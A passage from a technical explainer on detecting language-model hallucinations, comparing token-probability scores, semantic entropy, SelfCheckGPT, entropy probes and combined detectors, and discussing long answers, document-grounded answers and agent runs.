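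Their main measure is macro-F1. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad answers caught, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything. With log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored 0.67 on the pooled test answers. A threshold on perplexity scored 0.34, barely above the 0.33 for giving every answer the same label. A logistic regression that Shapiro and colleagues trained on summary statistics of each answer scored 0.43. The best threshold on a single statistic scored 0.48. That statistic tracks how evenly the model split probability between the written token and its strongest alternative, and averages the change from one token to the next. The regression and the single-statistic threshold both scored well below HALT, which suggests that reading the tokens in order helps. A text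 classifier that they trained on the same responses scored 0.62.

HALT's margin over perplexity is partly due to each method having to use one threshold for ten very different kinds of task, which is a bigger handicap for a raw score than for a trained network. The gap is smaller in AUROC, which needs no threshold. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on documents, HALT has an AUROC of 0.71 and perplexity 0.63.

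The results also call for caution because other models wrote most of the test responses. Shapiro and colleagues ran these responses through Llama to get the probability it would have given each token, a method called teacher forcing. This measures how improbable another model's text is under Llama, whereas a deployed monitor usually scores a model's own answers. When Llama wrote its own responses, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on the SQuAD reading questions, 0.65 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 0.59 on news summaries. I expect performance on a new task to fall anywhere in that range.

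The trained detector is also specific to one model. When Shapiro and colleagues gave the version trained on Llama log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B instead, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.51 expected from random labelling in the right proportions. Retraining takes only minutes on one graphics processor, but the operator first has to recompute the log-probabilities of all the training responses with each new model it adopts.

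### Which services return log-probabilities

Every score in this section depends on token probabilities, which a model's provider may not return. Operators can get them by running a model with downloadable weights themselves. Common serving software such as vLLM returns the log-probabilities, and LogitScope gives access to the full distribution for any model in the widely used Hugging Face format.

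OpenAI's services are more restricted. The OpenAI reference for its Responses interface lists log-probabilities as an optional output, and a user on the company's forum posted a working request for the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot, so a monitor gets no log-probabilities from those two.

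Google moved in the same direction. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users later reported losing them. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user says a request that had worked until that day returned an error message stating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support the feature. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are customers' reports and don't cover Gemini 4, so an operator should send a test request before designing a monitor around the feature.

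Even if providers restored access, log-probabilities would be harder to interpret for reasoning models, because these models write out their reasoning before the answer, and the probability of the answer is conditional on that reasoning. A model might give several years similar probabilities partway through its reasoning, pick 1874, and then copy that year into the answer with a probability near 1. The uncertainty would show up only in the reasoning tokens, so the monitor would need log-probabilities for those as well.

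An operator without access to log-probabilities can put the true-or-false question to the model repeatedly and count how often the reply is "true". Twenty replies give an estimate of P(True) with a standard error of up to 0.11, which is crude but may be enough to catch the worst cases. The operator can also run the finished answer through an open model and use that model's log-probabilities, as in HALT's teacher-forced tests. These measure how likely the answer is under the open model, so they may flag facts that only the larger model has learned. A third option is to compare repeated answers to the original question, as in the birthday example.

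## Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, the disagreement was obvious. Sentences are harder to compare because the same answer can be worded differently. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" once and "It's Paris" the next time, and a monitor that only checks whether the texts match would count this as disagreement. A monitor therefore needs a way to decide which answers mean the same thing, and a rule for turning the result into a score.

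The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy, the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. OATML introduced it in a 2023 conference paper and published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024.

### Semantic entropy step by step

The monitor starts by sending the same question to the model several times. OATML draws ten answers at temperature 1, leaving out very unlikely tokens. It also draws one answer at temperature 0.1, which represents the answer a user would see.

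Next, the monitor sorts the ten answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" meet this test. A second model checks for entailment. The monitor must give it the question along with the answers, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question like "What is the capital of France?" The second model can be a general chatbot or a smaller model trained only to recognise entailment.

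Testing all 45 pairs of ten answers in both directions would take 90 checks. The software instead compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. If all ten answers agree, this takes 18 checks.

Each group then needs a probability. The simpler version of the method just counts, so a group's probability is its share of the answers. The score is the entropy of these probabilities:

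semantic entropy = −Σ P(g) log P(g), summed over every group g

Suppose the monitor asks ten times when the town's first railway station opened. Six answers give 1874, three give 1847 and one gives 1881, in whatever wording. Then

semantic entropy = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, the score is 0. If all ten differ, it is log 10, or 2.30.

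The other version uses log-probabilities. It adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group and divides each sum by the total over all groups. Suppose each of the six answers with 1874 has a length-normalised probability of 0.8, each of the three with 1847 has 0.5, and the last has 0.4. The sums are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.4, which become 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06 after division, and the semantic entropy is 0.74. This is lower than the 0.90 from counting because a likely answer turns up more often in the sample and then also gets more weight. OATML found that the two versions perform about equally well, so an operator whose provider returns no log-probabilities can use counting with little loss in performance.

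Both versions give each question a single score, so the score is the same whether the user sees 1874 or 1881, even though only one sample in ten gave 1881. An operator who wants to judge the displayed answer should also check how many samples agree with it.

### What a grouping mistake does to the score

Grouping is the step most likely to go wrong. OATML asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and one gave only the year. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

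If the same thing happened with ten correct answers, seven with the full date and three with the year, the score would be 0.61 instead of 0. The system can also group answers that differ in meaning. OATML reports that it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. If the judge merged 1847 with 1874 in the railway example, the groups would be nine and one, and the score would fall from 0.90 to 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, these two mistakes would make the monitor flag the correct BSkyB answer and miss the doubtful railway answer.

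No single test avoids both mistakes. For its experiment on biographies, OATML used a looser one, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That test would have kept the BSkyB answers together, but it is also more likely to merge a vague answer with a specific one. The group recommends checking real examples from the intended use, which is good advice because how strict the test should be depends on whether the exact day matters to the user.

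Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, measured the benefit of better grouping. Their procedure merges identical answers, then answers whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are very close. It then uses an entailment model and finally reconsiders the borderline pairs. Replacing entailment-only grouping with this procedure raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.02 to 0.04 on questions without a document. When the model was given the source passage, the gain was 0.12 for Llama 3 8B and 0.17 for Qwen3 14B, though from low starting points of 0.61 and 0.53.

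### The *Nature* experiments and later tests

OATML used six chat models in its main experiments: Llama 2 at three sizes, Falcon at two and Mistral 7B. It tested them on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia, real Google searches, the life sciences and simple arithmetic problems. The models answered each question in a single sentence. The group withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. GPT-4 judged whether each low-temperature answer was right by comparing it with the reference answer.

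Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and its average for each model was between 0.78 and 0.81. Entropy without grouping by meaning averaged 0.691, so the grouping added about 0.1. P(True) averaged 0.698, even though its prompt included the sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations averaged 0.687.

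These AUROCs also include errors that a model had learned and repeated consistently, so the AUROC of semantic entropy should be higher for arbitrary answers alone. But the largest open model in the comparison was Llama 2 70B, and OATML had already noticed that P(True) improved with model size.

Later tests confirm both points. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) followed the same procedure on four of the datasets, using Llama 2 7B and two newer models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B. With five samples, the counting version had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.87, so the method still worked. But in Tong and colleagues' tests without documents, P(True) beat standard semantic entropy in three of four comparisons. On TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, for example, it scored 0.86 against 0.83.

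The results for a more capable model are much worse. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the bank BNY, reports AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.62 for standard semantic entropy with GPT-5.4 on seven datasets. On four of the seven, it was no better than guessing. Across the models tested, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions answered wrongly, depending on the dataset, which gave those questions a score of 0, the same as for a well-known fact.

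This failure may come partly from how the answers were grouped and not from GPT-5.4. Pawar and colleagues grouped two answers together if the similarity of their embeddings passed a cutoff between 0.80 and 0.95, instead of testing for entailment. In one of their examples, the correct date is 15 December 2022 and the fabricated answer changes only the year, to 2021. Two such sentences may well have nearly identical embeddings, so answers with different dates could end up in the same group.

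Their own results support this suspicion. They also computed Von Neumann entropy from the same similarities, without a cutoff. This score is the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, after the matrix is scaled so that they add up to 1. For two answers with a similarity of 0.96, the eigenvalues are 0.98 and 0.02 and the score is 0.10, where grouping would give 0. The score raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading amounts from handwritten cheques, so the samples contained useful differences that grouping had discarded. On the other five datasets the gain was at most 0.07, so grouping is not the whole explanation. Post-training may also make the samples agree more than they should.

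### Checking each sentence against the samples

A year before the *Nature* paper, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) proposed a method that needs only the model's text. The method splits the answer the user will see into sentences, samples further answers to the same prompt, and measures how well each sentence agrees with them. Unlike semantic entropy, it scores individual statements.

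They tried five ways of measuring agreement. The best one asks a chatbot, for each sample, whether the sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the score is the average. If 4 of 20 samples support the sentence that the station opened in 1874, it scores 0.80. The second-best uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, then averages these probabilities. Of the other three, one compares sentences by embedding similarity, one sets multiple-choice questions about the sentence and answers them from each sample, and one looks for the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples.

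The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, with all 1,908 sentences labelled by hand. GPT-3 generated the original passages at temperature 0 and the 20 samples at temperature 1. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over all thresholds. Random flagging gets 0.73 because 73% of the sentences contain errors.

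| Method | Area for inaccurate sentences |
|---|---|
| Random flagging | 0.730 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.832 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.875 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.820 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.843 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 |
| Entailment model | 0.925 |
| Asking a chatbot | 0.934 |

Both leading variants beat GPT-3's own token probabilities, but the test was fairly easy because GPT-3 had made up some entire passages. When Manakul and colleagues removed those passages and looked only for seriously wrong sentences, the best variant scored 0.53, compared with 0.39 for the mean log-probability and 0.30 for random flagging. Giving the chatbot the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples raised the score to 0.65.

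The SelfCheckGPT paper also tested scoring GPT-3's text with token probabilities from another model, LLaMA 30B. The mean log-probability scored 0.754, barely above random. Token entropy did better, at 0.808, but every variant of SelfCheckGPT scored higher.

A sentence can also fail the check because the samples don't mention the fact it states. If one biography includes a person's school and the other 20 leave it out, a chatbot will correctly reply that none of them supports the sentence, so a true detail gets the worst possible score. The entailment variant is less affected by this, because its score depends only on how strongly the model favours contradiction over entailment and ignores the "neutral" category.

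The rarest-word variant does surprisingly well for a method that only counts words. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends it by adding together the counts of words with very similar meanings, so that a synonym no longer looks rare. It measures similarity with Word2Vec, which represents each word as numbers based on the words that usually surround it. Rival facts often appear in the same surroundings, so adding their counts together could hide a disagreement between answers. The contradiction method of Dentan and colleagues instead relies on this similarity.

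### How many samples, and how random

A few samples can agree by luck. Suppose a model's true probabilities for three different answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two samples will match 46% of the time, but five will all match only 8% of the time, and ten less than 1%. Using few samples also makes the score coarse. With five samples, the counting version of semantic entropy can take only seven values, which gives the operator few choices of threshold.

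The benefits of sampling more answers shrink quickly. Going from 4 samples to 20 raised the correlation between the best SelfCheckGPT score and human ratings of whole passages only from 0.76 to 0.78. OATML considers about five samples plenty, while Pawar and colleagues found the best average results with ten. Extra samples also do little to detect a fabrication that the model gives a 95% probability, because all ten of ten sampled answers will repeat it 60% of the time.

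The best temperature varies from task to task. Pawar and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1.2 with a classifier that combines token and sampling scores. On HotpotQA, where a model has to combine several facts, a temperature of 1.2 gave the best AUROC, 0.71, compared with 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5. The added randomness broke up some of the cases in which every answer fell into one group. On AmbigQA, whose questions have several valid answers, the AUROC fell from 0.70 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.46 at 1.2. A temperature of 1 is a reasonable starting point, but operators should test it on their own questions before choosing a threshold.

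Rewording the question is another way to get varied answers, but in one study the gains were modest for the 24 answers it took per question. Tong and colleagues had the model write three paraphrases of each question and drew eight answers to each paraphrase. With their improved grouping, this raised the AUROC on TriviaQA with Qwen3 14B from 0.83 to 0.89. In the other three comparisons without documents, the gain ranged from almost nothing to 0.05. With documents, the paraphrases left the AUROC unchanged or lowered it slightly.

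### Getting the same accuracy for less

OATML estimates that semantic entropy, including the comparisons, takes roughly ten times as much computation as just answering the question. The operator can draw the samples in parallel, so the delay increases much less than the computation. But a model that reasons at length before answering has to repeat its reasoning for each sample. Checking sentence by sentence takes still more computation. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT test averaged eight sentences, so comparing each sentence with 20 samples takes an average of 160 calls to the chatbot per passage.

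Ciosek and colleagues, who work at Spotify, reduce the number of samples with a Bayesian estimate. The counting version of semantic entropy gives 0 for two matching answers and for ten, although ten are much stronger evidence. Their method considers all the group probabilities that could have produced the observed answers, weights them by how plausible they are, and averages the entropy. If there are K possible meanings and N samples, of which cⱼ have meaning j, the basic estimate is

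expected entropy = ψ(Kα + N + 1) − Σ [(α + cⱼ) ÷ (Kα + N)] × ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

The sum runs over all K meanings. ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm, and α sets how evenly the probability is assumed to be spread across meanings before any answers are sampled. With three possible meanings and α = 1, the formula gives 0.78 for two matching answers and 0.47 for ten.

The full method also uses log-probabilities. If the model gave the exact wording of an answer a probability of 0.95, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, so the estimated entropy is close to zero after a single sample. Nobody knows K, the number of possible meanings, in advance, so Ciosek and colleagues used 200 training questions to estimate how many meanings usually turn up. The entropy estimate has a variance, which lets the monitor stop sampling early on easy questions and draw more answers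 on hard ones.

They report that this adaptive version needs 41% fewer samples than standard semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. Its advantage is largest with few samples. The AUROCs below are averaged over the three models and four datasets, with the same number of samples for every question.

| Samples per question | Counting version | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|
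| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Even this reduced amount of sampling isn't always worth the extra computation. On Mistral Small, the adaptive method beat both P(True) and the log-probability of a single answer only once it averaged three samples per question.

### Predicting semantic entropy in one pass

An operator who runs the model on their own machines can avoid sampling almost entirely. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy would be high.

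To train the probe, they had the model answer each question once and saved the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, computed the semantic entropy by counting, and labelled it high or low. The probe, a logistic regression, learned to predict this label from the hidden state. Nobody had to mark answers right or wrong, because the labels came from the model's own samples. Once trained, the probe needs only the hidden state from a single answer. It works nearly as well with the hidden state at the last token of the question, so it can estimate the risk before the model starts answering.

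Across models and datasets, the probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC of between 0.7 and 0.95. The highest values came from a biomedical dataset with many yes/no questions, which have few possible answers, so the probe may have done well there just by recognising the type of question. A test with added context is more convincing. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

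Another way to catch wrong answers is to train a probe directly on correctness. Such probes and semantic entropy probes did about equally well on the kinds of questions they had trained on. On new kinds of questions, which matter because an operator can rarely predict what users will ask, the semantic entropy probes were ahead by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, depending on the model. The semantic entropy probes still did worse than the sampling methods they approximate. They should also miss a fabrication that the model repeats every time, since such a question would be labeled low-entropy in training.

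### Combining token and sampling scores

An operator who has already sampled ten answers, and whose provider returns log-probabilities, can use both semantic entropy and token probabilities, which can fail on different questions. When all ten answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy is 0, but the token probabilities may still be low. Pawar and colleagues found that when all samples fell into one group, wrong answers typically had higher token uncertainty than right ones on six of seven datasets. However, depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers in these cases had less token uncertainty than the median right answer.

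They compared several ways of using the ten samples. TopK needs only token probabilities:

TopK = mean token entropy over all samples + variance of the samples' mean log-probabilities

CoCoA, a method by Vashurin and others, multiplies the uncertainty of the answer on the screen by how much that answer differs on average from the samples:

CoCoA = −log p(answer) × average of (1 − similarity to each sample)

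Because this score is a product, it drops to zero when the samples repeat the answer word for word, even if the model gave the answer's tokens low probability. Stacked is a logistic regression on a few dozen token and sampling features, and training it requires answers already marked right or wrong. Gated uses semantic entropy when the samples fall into at least two groups by meaning, and a classifier on token features when they all fall into one.

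The table gives the AUROCs for GPT-5.4. CoCoA and Stacked each come in more than one variant, and the table shows one of each.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
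| Long documents | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cheques | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

GPT-5.4 returned the probability of only one token at each position, so TopK's entropy term was zero and its score was just the variance of the mean log-probability across samples. TopK still beat semantic entropy on every dataset.

Across all four models in the study, Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. It is therefore a sensible default for an operator who has labelled answers. TopK or CoCoA is a sensible default for an operator who doesn't. The evidence for any exact ranking is weak, because no dataset had more than 200 questions, the one with long documents had only 30, and on every dataset the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

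Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), who also developed MARS, combined 19 scores in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, including token probabilities, semantic entropy, P(True) and the model's stated confidence. They used 100 labelled answers to learn how to merge the scores. They measured the result with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most suspect answers helps no more than discarding answers at random, and 1 if every wrong answer is discarded before any correct one.

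| Method | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average after putting scores on a common scale | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum of calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Averaging the raw scores does badly because the scores with the largest values dominate. Putting them on a common scale fixes this for trivia, but on the GSM8K maths problems the average still falls below the best single score. For the last row, Bakman and colleagues converted each score into an estimated probability that the answer was correct, then fitted a linear model to weight them. This matched or beat the best single score in all four cases, by 0.04 at most. A decision tree fitted to the same 100 answers scored below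 0.5 in every case, so a simple combination is the better choice with this little labelled data.

Comparing the combination with the best single score understates the combination's advantage, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which of the 19 scores would be best. But computing all 19 means sampling repeatedly, paraphrasing the question and, for some scores, reading the model's internal states. For a gain of a few hundredths, it makes more sense to combine two or three scores that the monitor can compute from the same samples.

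## Scoring long answers, answers from documents and agent actions

The railway answer in the earlier sections stated one fact, so one score was enough to decide whether to flag it. A single score is of little use for longer output, such as biographies, summaries and reports, or for the work of agents, systems in which a model works through a task in steps using tools such as a search engine. If a biography makes 20 claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being fabricated, the chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even a perfect detector would therefore flag most such biographies, and the reader still wouldn't know which claims to doubt.

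The scores also get worse as answers get longer. One doubtful date barely changes a mean over several hundred tokens. Semantic entropy can instead be too high, because two biographies of the same person rarely contain exactly the same facts. Neither then entails the other, so ten samples can end up in ten groups even if every claim in them is true.

### Splitting a biography into claims

OATML found that having the model generate each sentence several times, given the text so far, and comparing the versions doesn't work well. The model could put the facts in many orders, so the versions can differ even if it would get all of them right. At the same point in a biography, it might write about the person's family in one version and their profession in the next.

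The group's solution is to ask about each fact directly:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text, each as its own sentence.
2. For each claim, a model writes several questions that the claim would answer.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question several times.
4. The software groups these answers and the original claim by meaning, and computes the semantic entropy for each question.
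5. The average over the questions is the claim's score.

This also avoids a weakness of SelfCheckGPT, which can penalise a true detail just because the other samples leave it out. Asking about the detail directly makes the model either repeat or contradict it.

OATML tested the procedure on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. All of them had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online, so GPT-4 was likely to get some facts right and make up others. The researchers checked the biographies' 150 claims by hand and found 45 to be false. GPT-4 wrote six questions per claim, in two batches of three because a single batch sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim. The researchers prompted it to avoid yes/no questions and not to reveal the answers in the questions. It then generated three short answers to each question.

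Suppose the text is a town history instead, and the claim is that the first railway station opened in 1874. When asked for the year, the model answers 1874, 1847 and 1881. Counting the original claim, 1874 appears twice and the other years once each, so the semantic entropy is 1.04. If four of the six questions ask for the year and the answers split the same way each time, while the other two ask what kind of building opened and always get "a railway station", the claim's score is 0.69. If only one question asks for the year, the score falls to 0.17, even though the model is just as unsure of the date. The group says that poorly aimed questions are the procedure's main source of errors.

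GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer a question about a claim it had just made. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the software gave that question the maximum entropy. This seems sensible, since a model that gives a birthplace in a biography and then answers "unknown" when asked for it has probably made it up.

The procedure had a clearly higher AUROC than two simpler checks. One asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed GPT-4 the new answers, asked ten times whether the claim was true, and counted the "yes" replies. The group also discarded the most suspect claims and measured the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy did best until 20% of the claims had been discarded, and beyond that P(True) was slightly ahead. Discarding 20% means removing 30 claims, which could at best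 raise accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. The test included only 45 false claims, and claims from the same biography are not independent, so P(True)'s narrow lead may well be noise.

This method requires a lot of extra generation. Each one-paragraph biography had about seven claims, and each claim needed 18 new answers, so checking one biography took nearly 130 answers, in addition to the questions and the comparisons.

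### How well short-answer scores carry over

This procedure could use many scores other than semantic entropy. Bakman and colleagues tried to adapt scores designed for short answers, including token probabilities, to long ones. They had Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini answer 50 biography questions and 50 questions about other subjects, such as computer game companies and the fall of the Berlin Wall. GPT-4o mini split the answers into claims in two passes, because the first pass often left several claims in one sentence. Llama's answers contained about 35 claims each, and GPT-4o mini's contained between 21 and 26.

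They compared three ways of scoring a claim:

- Score the claim as if it were the model's answer to the user's original question.
- Write a question specific to the claim, and score the claim as the answer to that question.
- Write the specific question, have the model answer it afresh, and score the new answer. If the new answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets the worst possible score.

Scoring a fresh answer generally worked best, and scoring the claim against the original question worked worst. This makes sense for token probabilities. "George Orwell was born in 1903" is an unlikely reply to "Who is George Orwell?", because a reply could begin in many other ways, but it is a very likely reply to a question about when Orwell was born. Averaging the scores from five questions per claim nearly always beat using one question, and usually beat taking the highest or lowest of the five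 scores.

Even with these changes, Bakman and colleagues found a "non-negligible performance drop" compared with short answers to trivia questions. The scores also did worse on the mixed subjects than on the biographies. An operator who has only seen results for trivia questions should therefore expect a monitor to do worse on reports and essays.

Some of the loss probably comes from the questions. One example in the question-writing prompt turns the claim that stock market speculation contributed to the Great Depression into "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?" The wording reveals the answer, and a model that tends to agree will say yes every time. Another example turns the claim that Abraham Lincoln is best known for leading the country through the Civil War into a question about his most significant contribution. A model could reasonably answer that it was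 ending slavery, and the true claim would then get the worst possible score because the answer doesn't match it.

Splitting an answer into claims can also leave some out. In one example, Llama's biography of the actor Andrew Shue gives him Emilio Estevez's role in *The Breakfast Club*, and the list of claims to check includes that error. The biography also says his character in the sitcom *Sister, Sister* was the love interest of one of the main characters, but the list omits that detail. The monitor can't flag a claim that isn't on the list, however uncertain the model was about it.

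The correctness labels are another possible source of error. The researchers didn't have reference answers for all of the thousands of claims, so they used SAFE, a program that searches Google for each claim and asks a language model whether the results support it. SAFE can mark a true but obscure claim as wrong because the search finds nothing. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from labeling errors, though probably not all of it.

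With five questions for each of Llama's 35 claims, checking one long answer takes about 175 questions. If the scoring method needs five samples per question, the model must generate nearly 900 short answers. That much computation may be acceptable for a legal brief, but probably not for ordinary chat.

### Scoring claims from token probabilities alone

An operator can avoid this sampling by using the probabilities the model produced as it wrote the text. The software computes a score for each token, works out which tokens belong to which claim, and combines the scores for each claim. The contradiction method of Dentan and colleagues works this way. In one of their examples, a model's answer makes nine claims, and only one, a price of $1,699, is wrong. Their method flags only the price, while the older method, CCP, also flags several correct claims.

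Speed matters for a monitor that has to keep pace with the model as it writes. Dentan and colleagues note that methods like CCP, which use a separate model to judge contradictions, can take longer than generating the answer. The steps their own method adds don't need a graphics processor.

Matching tokens to claims is easy when a claim has a few words of its own, like a price, but harder when the claim is spread through a sentence or across several. In another example from Bakman and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's answer about the games company Blizzard Entertainment includes a sentence that begins "Founded in 1991, it is recognized for its successful franchises" and then lists *Warcraft*, *StarCraft*, *Diablo* and *Overwatch*. The splitter turns the list into four claims, one for each game. Only the title belongs solely to the claim about *Diablo*. The claim's subject is named in the previous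 sentence, and it shares its verb with the other three claims.

If the software scores everything from "it is recognized" to "*Diablo*", any doubt about *StarCraft* also counts against *Diablo*, and the monitor may flag two claims when only one is doubtful. Scoring only the title avoids this, but it misses any doubt about the words the claims share. Uncertainty about whether the company developed these games or merely sold them would appear at the verb, and all four titles could still have high probabilities.

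Word order also affects what a token's probability measures. A model may write "The town's first railway station opened in 1874" or "In 1874 the town got its first railway station". In the first sentence, the probability of "1874" measures the model's confidence in the opening date. In the second, the year comes before any mention of a station, so a low probability may only mean that the text could have continued with many different years and events. Once the year is in the text, "first railway station" may be a likely continuation whether or not the year is right. No way of averaging the token probabilities fixes this, because none of them measures how likely 1874 is given that the sentence is about the station's opening. Asking the model directly when the station opened does measure that, which is the best argument for the extra computation needed to generate more answers.

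A reasonable compromise is to use token probabilities to pick out the most suspect claims and write questions only for those. This saves most of the computation, but it will miss doubtful claims that have high token probabilities.

### Answers based on documents

Many systems give the model documents to work from, such as a contract to summarise or search results to use in answering a question. A score based on the model's certainty is poorly suited to finding claims that the documents don't support.

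The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the question, the documents and everything it learned in training, and a high probability doesn't show which of these the answer came from. In the central bank example, training can lead the model to assign a probability near 1 to the old rate, 4.25%, even though the document gives the new one. A model can also add a chief executive's name to a summary of a press release that never mentions it. The name may be correct and appear in all ten samples, but this agreement only shows that the model learned the name, not that the press release contains it.

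The model can also be confident in a wrong answer that it took from the document. If a table lists revenue and profit side by side, the model may copy a number from the wrong column. That number gets a high probability because it appears in the text, and the model may give the same number on every draw.

Supplying a document also tends to reduce the model's uncertainty, as Kossen and colleagues found with Llama 2 7B. But 22% of its answers were wrong even when it had a passage containing the answer, and a monitor has to find those errors among answers that mostly look certain.

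Measured performance is correspondingly modest. On RAGTruth, Shapiro and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.63 for perplexity and 0.71 for HALT. They ran other models' answers through Llama 3.1 8B, so these scores don't show exactly how well a model's own probabilities would detect its fabrications. But on Llama's own news summaries, HALT scored even lower, at 0.59.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detection methods using the same tests on 17 datasets, including RAGTruth, news summaries, computer code, calls to software tools and ordinary questions. How well a method worked depended on both the task and the model. Confidence expressed in words was especially variable. Methods that read a model's internal states could reach higher scores than methods using only text or probabilities, but they didn't reliably do better. A method's good AUROC on trivia is therefore weak evidence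 that it will work on summaries, even with the same model.

Li and colleagues gave each response a single label because they found it hard to define smaller units consistently across such different tasks. A ten-sentence summary with one unsupported detail can therefore get the same label as one that is entirely fabricated. Single labels are reasonable for comparing methods, but an operator who wants to find the unsupported sentence needs a test that labels individual claims.

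With documents, a system can also check the answer more directly by splitting it into claims and having a second model compare each claim with the text. SelfCheckGPT did better when the checking model saw the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of more samples. The document is already in the system, so the only extra work is one check per claim. Uncertainty scores shouldn't be the main safeguard, but they are still a useful addition, for instance where a document is vague and the model has to guess what it means.

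An operator with access to log-probabilities could also score the answer twice, with and without the document. If removing the document hardly changes the probability of 4.25%, the figure probably came from memory. But the probability would also hardly change for a correct answer that the model had already learned in training, so the comparison only shows which claims most need checking.

### Why confidence in each step doesn't add up

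An agent may search for a page, read the result, open a file and then write an answer, and a monitor could score each step. But the operator usually wants to know whether the whole run will succeed, and the step scores don't establish that.

If each step of a two-step run succeeds 80% of the time, a confidence of 0.8 at each step is perfectly calibrated. But when the run succeeds only if both steps do, its success rate also depends on whether the steps tend to fail together. The rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% if the steps are independent, 80% if they always fail together, perhaps because both depend on the same misreading of the task, and 60% if they never fail together.

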